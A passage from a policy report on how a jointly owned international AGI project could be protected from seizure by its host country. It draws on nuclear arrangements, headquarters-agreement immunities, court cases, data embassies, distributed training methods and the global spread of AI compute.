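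Geoffrey Forden, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Thomson, a former British diplomat, applied the idea to Iran, the hardest available case. In *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (2007), they proposed that Iran and several other governments jointly own an enrichment plant in Iran, and that Iran give up enrichment anywhere else. Foreign staff would work in the plant, and technical measures would stop Iran from running the centrifuges alone after a takeover. They argued that the world would learn much more about Iran's programme this way than it could from outside. One objection is that Iranian engineers could use the experience they gained there in a secret plant, which the technical measures would not prevent.

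The idea returned in the spring of 2025, when American and Iranian negotiators discussed a consortium that would enrich uranium for several countries in the region. Iran insisted on enriching on its own soil, and the United States wanted the plant elsewhere. Iran had some reason to care about the location after its experience with Eurodif. In June Israel attacked Iran, and the United States then bombed Iran's main enrichment sites.

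By 2024, other countries would have had much less warning of an Iranian bomb than the planners of 1946 had counted on. The 2015 nuclear agreement was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. After the United States left the agreement, Iran installed better centrifuges and enriched more uranium, and in 2024 American officials estimated that it could have enough material in one or two weeks. Iran would have needed longer to turn the material into a weapon. Still, a safeguard that depends on delay has to be revised whenever the technology improves.

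### How much warning would a seized AI project give?

The 1946 plan offered a year of warning because a host that seized the plants would still have had to adapt them, produce the material and build the weapons. A host that seized a finished AI model could use it the same day, since the data centre would already be running it. The host could also send a two-terabyte copy elsewhere in under half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection.

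After a seizure, the host would still need time to turn a model into military power. To disarm its rivals in the way MacAskill and Hadshar imagine, it might need months or years to build factories and weapons, though perhaps only days to begin attacking computer networks. If it seized the project before AGI existed, it would also have to train the next model with whatever staff had stayed. So the partners might have plenty of warning early in the project but very little near the end, when they would need it most.

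The signal might also be missing. Expelling the foreign engineers would be obvious, but a host could give no signal if it secretly copied the weights and left the project running. The 1946 rule that made the operation itself illegal, whatever its purpose, would help somewhat. MacAskill's limit on training outside the project works this way, and a very large training run is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. But running a stolen model for a few hundred officials would be far easier to hide.

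On the other hand, partners with their own copies of the model and enough compute would be level with the host on the day of the seizure. They might later fall behind if the host had most of the compute, because it could use its copy to build a better model, then use that one to build another. A country with a hundred atomic bombs can deter one with a thousand, because a hundred are enough to destroy its cities, but nobody knows whether there is a point in AI at which being behind stops mattering.

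Even with a year's warning, the partners would need a way to respond. Bombing can set back an enrichment plant, but it can't destroy a model if the host has hidden a copy. And if the host were the United States, its partners would not seriously consider bombing it.

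## What does a headquarters agreement protect, and has the protection held?

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in February 1946, forbids governments to search or seize the UN's own property. It became a pattern for later headquarters agreements, in which a host country promises an international organisation certain rights on its soil. Governments that founded a joint AI project by treaty could give it the same rights, which on paper would exempt it from most of the powers a host has over an ordinary AI company. But the drafters of these texts were thinking of offices, files and bank accounts, so it is not always clear how their clauses would apply to data centres and models.

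### Buildings and computers

The central rule is inviolability: the host's officials may not enter, search or take an organisation's premises without its consent. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955), CERN's agreement with Switzerland, bars Swiss officials from the laboratory's land and buildings unless the director-general or an authorised deputy expressly agrees. The European Patent Organisation's rules, reproduced on the legal website IPPT, treat consent as given in a fire or similar disaster. At an AI laboratory with the same protection, police with a warrant to investigate espionage would still need the laboratory's consent to enter.

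It therefore matters who can consent to police entry on the project's behalf. Under MacAskill's plan, the American government could use its majority of the votes to let in its own police, unless the treaty made such consent a major decision.

The UN's property, wherever it is and whoever holds it, is also immune from "search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference". A project that owned its chips would keep this protection even if they were in somebody else's building. Renting the building need not be a problem, because a treaty can name the addresses that count as premises. CERN uses its French site under a lease signed in September 1965, according to Google Arts & Culture, and CERN also lists a lease from Switzerland.

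Renting the computers themselves would be riskier. A project that bought computing time from a cloud company would own neither the chips nor the building that housed them. The company would have no immunity, so the host could requisition its chips or order it to disconnect the project. The project could call this a "form of interference" with its work, but the convention protects property, and a contract for computing time is a weak form of property when the supplier must obey its own government.

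Europe's shared supercomputers have a related weakness. A 2021 European Union regulation gives EuroHPC, which is helping to fund LUMI-AI, full ownership of the largest machines and joint ownership of mid-sized ones with the countries that host them, but an institution in the host country runs each machine. The EU's protocol on immunities (2012) covers EuroHPC and its own staff, but not the local operator's employees, who have the keys and passwords. The host has little reason to exploit this gap, because it and any countries that share the hosting already receive at least half of the computing time on the largest machines. A 2024 regulation lets these sites become "AI factories" if their computers can train large general-purpose models, so these protections are the nearest thing to legal immunity that jointly owned AI computers have today.

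### Are model weights "archives"?

The UN's archives, and all documents it owns or holds, are inviolable wherever they are. If model weights count as archives, the host country is not allowed to copy them, even if it takes no chips.

A European case about computer files is the best guide. In July 2016 Slovenian police searched the country's central bank while investigating how officials had restructured a commercial bank. They took everything in the governor's email account and all the files from 2012 to 2014 on his office computer and laptop. The governor also sat on the governing council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which objected that some of the files belonged to its archives. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the ECB's side on every point in its *Judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia* (2020).

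The court's reasoning would help an AI project considerably. The court held that the ECB's archives were protected even in another institution's building, so the weights should be legally protected in a commercial data centre. The EU could not show which of its documents the police had taken, but the court inferred that they had taken some, because they had seized so many files from a man with that job. An AI project would often have the same difficulty, since it might not know what the police had copied. The court also held that Slovenia's steps to keep the files confidential did not excuse it.

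The court's definition of archives covers documents of any type and in any medium that an EU body produces or receives in its work. Zieliński, in *Inviolability of the archives of the European Central Bank*, describes its scope as very broad. Some newer legal texts explicitly list computer data. But a host could argue that archives are records of what an organisation has said and done, while a model is a product or a machine. That argument would be stronger if the project sold copies of its models. The founders could settle the matter with one sentence defining archives to include weights, code, training data and research records.

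The remedy in the Slovenian case was much weaker than the court's reasoning. The court ruled that Slovenia had broken the law but did not fine it, though the European Commission could have asked for a fine in a second case. The judgment also came almost four and a half years after the 2016 search, and if the police had copied an AI model in that search, it would have been worthless by then.

The partners would also want the right to send a backup of the model weights abroad. The UN may export articles for its official use despite any national restrictions, but it is doubtful whether a file sent over a cable counts as an "article". The 1930 charter of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank in Basel that serves central banks, has a better model. It exempts the bank from any "prohibition or restriction of gold or currency export or import". An AI treaty could use the same wording with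 model weights in place of gold.

### Staff and electricity

Most UN officials are immune from prosecution only for what they say or do in their official work, while the most senior have a diplomat's full immunity. Police who suspected an engineer of stealing a model could arrest her on the ground that theft was no part of her job. The UN convention expressly protects visiting experts from arrest but has no such provision for ordinary officials.

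The host's own citizens tend to have even less protection. A United Nations committee noted in 1946 that the American delegate had reservations about exempting officials from tax and national service, because of the effect on American citizens. When the United States joined the convention in 1970, it excluded its citizens and permanent residents from both exemptions. So if Congress brought back conscription, the government could draft an American engineer out of a joint project and assign him to similar work for the army. Swiss employees of CERN can also be called up. The laboratory and the Swiss government agree on a short list of people who are excused from military service, and in a mobilisation the director-general may ask to postpone the call-up of others. The EU protocol is better for a joint project, because it protects staff "whatever their nationality" from legal proceedings over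 their official acts.

Foreign staff gain more from a headquarters agreement. Switzerland must make it easier for CERN's employees and guests to enter, stay and leave, and it exempts them from its usual immigration controls. A clause like this would prevent the host country from applying most kinds of pressure through visas, and would probably have prevented a raid like the one on the Korean battery plant in Georgia. It would not necessarily let a foreign engineer see export-controlled technology, so an AI treaty would have to grant that access separately.

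The UN convention, CERN's Swiss agreement, the BIS charter and the EU protocol have no clause guaranteeing electricity, but the UN's separate 1947 headquarters agreement with the United States does. If the power supply in New York is interrupted, American authorities must treat the UN's needs as equal in importance to those of essential government agencies. That promise is reasonable for an office building, but a host might hesitate to make it for a data centre using five gigawatts, because keeping it in a severe shortage could mean cutting off a city.

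### How a host can lawfully get out

CERN's agreement with Switzerland also has a large exception. Nothing in the agreement limits the Swiss government's right to take precautions for the country's security. If the government uses this right, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on measures to protect the laboratory's interests. When Congress approved the UN's headquarters agreement, it added a similar exception for America's right to safeguard its own security. The Swiss exception has done little harm to CERN, a physics laboratory, but a government could describe almost anything it did to an AGI project as a security precaution.

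The BIS charter has no such exception. It makes the bank's property immune from seizure "in time of peace and in time of war", and in the *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) Switzerland promised six other governments not to repeal or amend the charter without their agreement. The founders wanted a safe place for central banks' gold and currency, so they had to consider how the host would behave in a war. An AI project would need the same kind of promise from its host.

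| | UN convention, 1946 | CERN and Switzerland, 1955 | BIS charter, 1930 | EU protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Immune from seizure and interference | Immune from seizure and interference | Immune from seizure in peace and war | No measure of constraint without the EU court's permission |
| Archives | Inviolable | Inviolable | No clause | Inviolable |
| Exception for the host's security | None | Yes | None | None |
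| Who settles disputes | International Court of Justice | Tribunal of three | Arbitral tribunal | EU Court of Justice |
| How the host can end it | By leaving the UN | Two years' notice, if talks on changes fail | Only if the other signatories agree | By leaving the EU, or a treaty change that all members accept |

Under CERN's agreement, either side can take a dispute to a three-member tribunal. Each side appoints one member, and those two choose the third, who presides. If they cannot agree, the president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) chooses, so a host cannot block the case by refusing to agree on the third member. But the agreement lacks two provisions an AI project would want, deadlines and a power for the tribunal to order an immediate halt while it considers the case.

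Two years' notice would give the partners plenty of time to copy a model and train their own staff, but probably not to build replacement data centres. When Britain left the European Union, the buildings and property that the Union was already using there kept their protection until they were no longer in official use. A similar rule would let the partners remove their share of an AI project in an orderly way after the notice runs out.

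### Would selling AI services weaken the immunity?

The projects that MacAskill and Bostrom describe would make money, and American law gives less immunity to an organisation that does business. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives organisations designated by the president the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. That immunity was nearly complete in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue foreign governments over their commercial activities in the United States.

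In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the narrower, modern immunity. Fishermen and farmers in Gujarat, India, had sued a branch of the World Bank that had lent money for a coal-fired power plant, which they said had ruined their water and their catch. The fishermen and farmers still lost, because lower courts found that the conduct they complained of had taken place mainly in India. A joint project that sold AI services from a data centre in Virginia could not argue that its conduct had taken place mainly abroad.

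*Jam* concerned private lawsuits, so it does not allow the government to seize anything. The 1945 act separately protects an organisation's property from search and confiscation. But someone who won a lawsuit could probably ask a court for the property the project used for its business, including its chips. The president can also withdraw the act's privileges by executive order. The Supreme Court noted that an organisation's founding treaty can grant wider immunity than the act does, and partners who chose an American site should insist on that.

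An organisation can also lose its immunity altogether through commercial success. Once Intelsat had private competitors, they complained that its treaty privileges were unfair. In 2000 Congress passed a law pressing it to privatise, and the following year it became an ordinary company without immunity. An AI project that competed with American companies would face the same complaint much sooner.

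### Companies without immunity

Bostrom's AGI Corp would have much less legal protection than an international organisation. The host's ordinary powers of search and requisition would apply to it. Its foreign owners would depend on the host's property law and on any investment treaty between their country and the host. These treaties usually let a government take property for a public purpose if it pays compensation, and let investors claim that compensation in arbitration. The United States has no modern investment treaty with Britain, Germany, the Netherlands or Japan, all of which would be founders under MacAskill's plan.

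Older commercial treaties may protect less than their wording suggests. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned an electronics factory from an Italian subsidiary of the American company Raytheon, because Raytheon was about to close it and dismiss the workers. A higher Italian official annulled the order sixteen months later, but by then the subsidiary was bankrupt. The United States took the case to the ICJ under its treaty of friendship and commerce with Italy. In 1989 the court ruled that Italy had not broken the treaty and owed nothing, largely because the subsidiary had already been close to insolvency. It also held that an act could be unlawful under Italian law without being "arbitrary" under the treaty.

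A company can have immunity if governments grant it. The Bank for International Settlements is a limited company with shares, and a group of American private banks, including J. P. Morgan, helped to found it, but it has immunity under a treaty. An AGI Corp could have similar protection if the host signed a treaty with the governments of its main shareholders. The host would probably want something in return, such as a limit on what the company could refuse to do for the host's military.

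### Data embassies

The nearest existing model for protected computers abroad is the data embassy, a set of servers in one country that another country controls. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg, under an agreement the two governments signed in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important state records there, such as the population and land registers, so that its government can keep working after a cyberattack or an invasion. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the server room without Estonia's permission. The two countries needed a new treaty because ordinary embassy law was written for diplomats, and it was unclear whether it covered servers in a data centre that Estonia didn't own.

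Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would go further, offering foreign governments whole data centres under their own laws. It would also let commercial operators serve customers under a foreign country's law. Because the draft is meant for AI, it is closer to what a joint project would need than Estonia's backup is. But a host can repeal its own law more easily than it can leave a treaty, so the partners would need to rely on the intergovernmental agreements that the draft envisages.

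Estonia's arrangement has worked partly because Luxembourg has no use for the Estonian land register and the servers take up little space and power. A partner could store a backup of a model's weights in the same way, and might even claim the weights as its own state archives. To protect the computers that run the model, the partners would need a similar promise for a site thousands of times larger, from a host that might very much want what was inside.

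### Immunity in court

Immunity has sometimes restrained a powerful host. The best example is the United States' attempt to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN, which had been in New York since 1974. In December 1987 Congress banned the organisation from keeping an office in the country, and the attorney general ordered the mission to close by 21 March 1988. The UN replied that its headquarters agreement obliged the United States to let the mission stay, and asked for arbitration under the agreement. The United States refused. In April the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the United States had to accept arbitration, but it still refused.

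The Justice Department asked a federal court in New York to enforce the closure, but in June Judge Edmund Palmieri declined. He reasoned that Congress can override a treaty only if it makes its intention clear, and that this law did not mention the headquarters agreement. The government decided not to appeal, and the mission stayed open. The treaty therefore protected the mission within about three months, through the host's own courts, although Congress could have reversed the result by adding a sentence to the law.

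The United States has been more successful at keeping people out. In November 1988 it refused a visa to the organisation's leader, Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the General Assembly, and the UN held the debate in Geneva instead. In 2025 it denied visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and his delegation, and he spoke by video. The UN objected both times but had no quick way to make the United States issue the visas. An AI project whose foreign engineers were denied entry could not move abroad temporarily, as the General Assembly did.

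After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, other Arab states wanted to move the World Health Organization's (WHO) regional office from Alexandria to Jordan. The agreement with Egypt provided for two years' notice, but governments disagreed about whether that clause covered a move. The International Court of Justice advised in 1980 that, whichever reading was right, the WHO and Egypt had to consult each other in good faith and give reasonable notice. The office stayed in Egypt. Partners in an AI project should therefore not count on being able to withdraw at once if they lose trust in the host, unless the agreement expressly gives them that right.

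Immunity also held in 1939, but with an unintended result. The BIS kept some gold for the Czechoslovak central bank at the Bank of England. After German troops occupied Prague in March, the Czech bank, under German pressure, ordered about 23 tonnes of it transferred to Germany's account. According to a wartime history by the Bank of England, the British chancellor told Parliament that the treaties protecting the BIS prevented the government from stopping the transfer. The immunity covered orders from the BIS's customers, with no exception for orders given under duress.

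The same could happen to an AI project. If the host controlled the director through threats, immunity might keep out the partners' auditors and any court investigation. Partners would want the treaty to suspend the director's authority if there was good evidence of coercion. Immunity also binds only the governments that have agreed to it. The United States had not signed the BIS treaty, and in 1941 it froze the bank's American assets, which stayed frozen for most of the decade.

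### UN property in Jerusalem and Yemen

Israel's dispute with UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, shows what a determined government can do. Israel captured East Jerusalem in 1967 and treats it as part of its territory, while the UN and most governments regard it as occupied. Israel joined the 1946 convention in 1949, and the UN holds that the convention applies in East Jerusalem whoever is sovereign.

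In October 2024 Israel's parliament banned UNRWA from operating in what Israel considers its territory, and in November the government ended the 1967 agreement under which the agency had worked. UNRWA's staff left its compound in Sheikh Jarrah, a district of East Jerusalem, in January 2025. That December, police and city officials entered the compound, citing unpaid local taxes from which the UN said it was exempt, and raised an Israeli flag. Parliament then passed a law that cut off the agency's water and electricity, removed it from the Israeli legislation that implements the 1946 convention, and let the government take its land. In January 2026 bulldozers demolished buildings in the compound.

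On 25 August more than 50 Israeli personnel with four armoured vehicles entered the agency's vocational training centre at Kalandia while 20 of its staff were there. It was their fifth unauthorised entry since May, according to Anadolu's *UN condemns Israeli raid on Qalandia Training Center in occupied East Jerusalem*, and this time they stayed. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, justified the seizure by citing the involvement of UNRWA employees in terrorism and in the attack of 7 October 2023, as i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026) reports. The UN had dismissed nine employees in 2024 because they might have taken part in that attack. But the convention protects buildings regardless of how the staff behave.

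In October 2025 the UN obtained an ICJ opinion that Israel had to respect the UN's immunities, including UNRWA's. Israel rejected the opinion. Xinhua's *UN chief condemns Israeli takeover of UN training center in East Jerusalem* (2026) reports that the secretary-general demanded the centre back after the August seizure. Twelve countries, eight of them in the EU, called the action unlawful, according to Benari's *12 countries condemn Israel over UNRWA center evacuation in Jerusalem* (2026). Ten Palestinian residents and two human rights groups have challenged the underlying laws in Israel's High Court, though The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to hear challenge to laws restricting UNRWA operations* notes that UNRWA is not one of the petitioners. So far the buildings have not been returned. The American judge in 1988 could assume that Congress had not meant to break a treaty. Israeli judges would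 find it difficult to assume the same of their parliament, because it named UNRWA and expressly removed its protection.

The UN's losses in Yemen have been worse. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls the capital, Sanaa, seized 13 UN employees in raids in June 2024. By June 2026 they were holding 73, according to Khabar News Agency's *UN Reports 73 Staff Detained by Houthis, Demands Immediate Release* (2026). They have entered UN offices several times, and in September 2026 they seized a shared UN compound in the town of Mokha, along with its fuel, according to Xinhua's *UN voices concern over seizure of aid facility in Yemen's Mokha by Houthis* (2026). Two of the detained employees have died. The second was Mohammad el Shami, a Yemeni who worked for the UN's human rights office, according to The National's *UN outrage as staff member dies in Houthi custody* (2026).

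How the staff were treated depended heavily on their nationality. In October 2025 the Houthis held 20 people in the UN's compound in Sanaa, 15 of them foreigners, and within days the foreigners were free to leave the country. The long-term detainees are nearly all Yemenis. The convention formally gives them the same immunity for their official work as foreign staff, but no foreign government has the same reason to bargain for them.

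The UN's only responses have been to demand their release, move senior staff to Aden and suspend some of its aid. In November it was still asking for access to the prisoners and an investigation into el Shami's death, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026). Most governments do not recognise the Houthis as Yemen's government, so this is not quite a host breaking its agreement. But a joint AI project could face the same problem if the government that signed its treaty lost control of the territory where the project was located.

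### What a treaty can do without force

Immunity is most useful against a host that wants to appear to obey the law. Without it, a government can copy the weights under a search warrant and call this an ordinary investigation. Immunity makes the warrant invalid, so the government has to abandon the search or openly break a treaty. It also gives a police officer or data centre manager a legal reason to refuse an order, which they can present to a judge. In the United States, that could be enough to delay a seizure for weeks or months, as it was for the Palestinian mission.

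A headquarters agreement also makes a breach easier for the partners to recognise. They might argue for months over whether a new regulation was a form of pressure, but they would be unlikely to disagree that soldiers entering an inviolable building was a breach. The planners of 1946 wanted this kind of warning, though secret copying would still give none.

A treaty does very little to stop a host that has decided to accept the penalty for breaking it. The UN has no force that could retake a building in Jerusalem or free a prisoner in Sanaa, and a joint AI project would have none either. In the formula from earlier in the report, immunity adds somewhat to the penalty C, mostly through lost reputation, but the added penalty does not grow with the value of the project. Immunity also barely changes q, the share the host could obtain by seizing the project, because the computers would still work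 after a breach. To reduce q, the partners would have to put some of the computers, or some of the control over them, outside the host's territory.

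## Does spreading the computers over several countries help?

The most direct way to limit what a host can take is to build part of the project somewhere else. Under the draft treaty that Forethought published with MacAskill's plan, half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in one or more of the other founding countries. MacAskill gives the United States half partly to make the plan attractive to it, and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and the supply is easier to expand. Bostrom suggests that AGI Corp could, as far as security allows, place a significant portion of its data centres abroad, along with intellectual property such as the model weights. A government that knew it would not get these assets might be less inclined to confiscate the rest.

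Bostrom also points out that if the United States broke its promises, the countries hosting the other data centres could seize them as a last resort. The planners of 1946 relied on the same threat when they proposed a strategic balance of atomic plants.

Spreading the computers over several countries protects the chips far better than it protects the model's weights. If the model had 2 trillion weights and took up 4 terabytes, a link carrying 100 gigabits a second could send a full copy across a border in a little over five minutes. The host's data centres also need a working copy to run the model. The chips in other countries, however, would stay where they are. How much that helps the partners depends on whether distant data centres can work as one project before a seizure, and on how well each part could operate alone afterwards.

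### How distant sites can train one model

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and work out how much to change every weight in the model. If two sites each process half the batch, they have to combine their results before the next step, or their copies of the model will diverge. Each exchange includes a change for every weight, so it is about as large as the model itself, and a large training run may need more than a million exchanges.

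Distance itself is a fairly small problem. A signal in optical fibre covers 1,000 kilometres in about 5 milliseconds, so it can cross the Atlantic in well under a tenth of a second. One step of a very large training run might take five seconds. It is much harder to send terabytes of data at every step without leaving the chips idle.

In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research organisation Epoch AI considers training a model of 72 trillion weights on 23 data centres in the eastern United States, with 10 gigawatts of power and 4,800 kilometres of fibre between them. Epoch estimates that the network would slow training by at most 5% and add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. But each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable between Virginia and Spain.

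A company can bury more fibre beside a motorway for a modest sum, but a project shared with Britain, Japan and Australia would need the same capacity across oceans. Canada is the only other founder in MacAskill's plan with a land route to the United States, though it may also be the founder that the United States could most easily pressure.

Sites can also exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the total change. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), sites can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Later versions round each number to 4 bits and send the data while training continues. But the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight had about the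 same effect as losing a third of the compute, so a 100-day run would take about 150 days to produce an equally good model.

More recent results suggest a smaller loss. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) compared models of up to 9 billion weights trained on eight separate groups of chips with models trained in the ordinary way. At the largest size, the average scores were 68.0 against 67.8 on text tests and 55.3 against 56.2 on image tests.

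They also trained a model of 12 billion weights on chips in four regions of the United States. The training ran about as fast as with all the chips in one place, while ordinary training across the same regions was more than ten times slower. They admit that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because they had not arranged extra bandwidth. The training also took place within one company and one country.

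The table shows the bandwidth that eight data centres would need to keep their chips computing 90% of the time, if each step took one second. The figures for 5 billion weights come from simulations by Douillard and colleagues. The last column shows those figures multiplied by 400, as a rough estimate for the 2-trillion-weight model.

| Method | 5 billion weights | 2 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
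| Ordinary training | 183 gigabits a second | 73 terabits a second |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per number | 3 gigabits a second | 1.2 terabits a second |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per number | 0.75 gigabits a second | 0.3 terabits a second |

The transatlantic cable MAREA can carry 200 terabits a second. Ordinary training would use more than a third of that capacity, and the method that needs the least bandwidth would use less than a five-hundredth. If that method works as well on very large models as on small ones, oceans will not prevent a joint project from training across continents.

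The link need not be perfect either. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over long-distance fibre with a toy model of only 22,000 weights, and found that sites could miss 2% of the exchanges with little harm to the result. In the early training of a small language model, missing 20% of the exchanges raised the model's error by about 2%.

Some groups train models without any dedicated fibre. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that contributors trained over ordinary internet connections, and anyone could join or leave. The training used roughly a thousandth of the computation that Epoch estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the largest runs.

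*Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run on 330 machines, most with consumer chips, that divided the model itself among the participants. A site that held only some of a model's layers could not run the model alone, which might appeal to partners worried about a raid. With DiLoCo, by contrast, every site needs a complete and recent copy, so each host country would have the whole model in its territory.

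One part of modern training, reinforcement learning, is easier to spread out. The model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Remote sites can generate these attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't have to stay synchronised with the site that updates the weights. Epoch describes one such run that involved more than 800 machines. A project could divide the work this way, but the partners should be careful about accepting only the job of generating attempts. If their data centres lacked the fast internal networks needed to update a large model, their half of the chips would be worth much less than the host's after the project split up.

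### Where the world's AI computers are

AI compute is very unevenly spread across the world. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving 18% for everyone else. The American share is still growing, and was 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Three of MacAskill's founders, Britain, Germany and Japan, used to be leading countries in supercomputing but now have "marginal roles" in AI supercomputers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Of the 20 largest markets for big cloud data centres, 15 are American and only one, Dublin, is in Europe, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*. Tokyo and Sydney dropped off that list in the past year.

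Still, only the project's own computers need to be split equally between the host and the other founders. If the largest training run of 2030 takes 5 gigawatts, as Belfield expects, the other founders would have to supply 2.5. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects that would add up to 4 gigawatts in South Korea and 3.6 in Canada. Either country could therefore hold the partners' half if companies build what they have announced, which is far from certain. If the run took 10 gigawatts, as in Epoch's example, the partners' half would be 5 gigawatts, and the two countries would have to divide it between them.

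Governments can shorten the delays. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the returns on data centres and found that the time it takes to get power affects those returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do. A partner with expensive electricity could therefore still attract its share of the project by speeding up permits and grid connections.

The compute outside the project is a bigger problem for the partners. If the world's compute is counted as 100 units, 72 of them are in the United States. If the project put 10 units there and 10 in partner countries, the United States would have another 62 on its soil. After seizing the project's 10 units there, the government might use the Defense Production Act to take over about a third of the other 62. It would then have about 30 units against the partners' 10. The partners could requisition other computers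 too, but all the countries outside the United States and China have only 18 units in total.

Ownership adds to the imbalance. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute, some of it outside the United States, so renting computers there carries the same risk. The project or the partner governments should therefore own the chips in those data centres, and local staff should run them.

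### Would an equal split deter seizure or start a race?

If the project needed 100 days to train its next model on all its chips, a host that seized half the chips and had a full copy of the weights would need about 200 days, as would the partners with the other half. That is slow but still practical, since Epoch AI estimates that training runs stop making economic sense at about nine months.

The delay would be much shorter if the host waited until the run was nearly over. With DiLoCo, both sides would have a recent copy of the partly trained model, so each would only need to finish training it. The table shows how many days each side would need, depending on the host's share of the combined compute after the split.

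| Host's share of the chips | Whole run: host | Whole run: partners | Last tenth of the run: host | Last tenth of the run: partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 133 | 400 | 13 | 40 |
| 90% | 111 | 1,000 | 11 | 100 |

The 75% row is the case where the United States also took a third of its other domestic compute. If it acted ten days before the end of the run, it would have the finished model after 13 days, almost four weeks before the partners. It might think sole control of its half was well worth a three-day delay.

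The software would probably not hinder a split. Douillard and colleagues designed their method to continue training when a group of chips fails, so the other groups would also continue if a host cut off its site. A small central program combines the updates, but it runs on ordinary processors, so each side could set up its own version in advance.

If the computers are split equally between the host and its partners, the host has little reason to seize the project for gain. In the seizure formula given earlier, q would be about 0.5, slightly less than the 0.52 that the United States would have by staying in. The value of denying the technology to others, d, would be close to zero because the partners would still have it. But q would be higher if the host could add domestic compute, and the partners cannot easily prevent that.

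The partners would also have to act together. MacAskill's draft does not specify how the other eight founders would divide their half of the chips. If they split it equally, each would have about 6% of the project's chips and would need more than four years to complete a run that takes the whole project 100 days. They would have to agree within days on who was in charge, while a single government would control the host's half. Putting all the partners' chips in one country would avoid this problem, but that country would become a second host, with half the project's chips, a full copy of the weights and its own temptation to seize the project.

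A split would be bad for both sides even if neither gained an advantage over the other. One of MacAskill's main reasons for a joint project is that a project without close competitors could pause for a few months if its models seemed dangerous. After a seizure, two projects would have the same model and strong reasons to distrust each other, so neither could safely pause. A host that cared about this would have a reason not to seize the project. But a host that expected its partners to break away first might seize it before they did, as in the race to rearm that Schelling described.

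New chips would decide much of the race that followed. World AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), so a side that got no new chips would see its share fall by almost half during a 200-day run. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Epoch estimates that without foreign memory, the Chinese company Huawei might make only about 1% as much AI compute as Nvidia by 2028. The United States would be less exposed to a cut-off, because it has a large memory maker and many of the companies that design AI chips. Neither side could be sure of winning, which is perhaps the best argument that an equal split would deter a seizure.

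That argument is weakest close to AGI, when a side that had the finished model four weeks before the other might use it to increase its lead. A host that expected this would see the partners' half of the computers as a reason to hurry.

### What happened at Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and household appliances. It makes most of its wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, in Germany and Britain. It then sends about 70% of its European output to China for cutting and packaging, mainly to a factory in Dongguan.

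On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the 1952 law to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, because he feared that its technology and production would leave Europe. Within about a week, a court in Amsterdam had suspended the chief executive, who was also Wingtech's founder, and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. The Dutch state had taken control of a foreign-owned company without expropriating its owner.

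China responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting their products. The managers in Dongguan told their staff to disregard orders from the Netherlands, and in late October Nexperia's head office stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan factory, saying it had not paid for them. The European side then had too little capacity to finish its wafers into chips, and the Chinese factory was running out of wafers to finish. Carmakers on three continents worried about their supplies, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

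China started to allow exports again in November, and on the 19th, seven weeks after invoking the law, the minister suspended his order. But the court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not get its company back.

The dispute has continued through 2026, with each side using its own courts. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that a Dongguan court ordered a freeze on 2.14 billion yuan (about $318 million) of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries. Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026) reports that Wingtech had asked for the freeze in its lawsuit for 8 billion yuan in damages. Nexperia said the freeze would not affect daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

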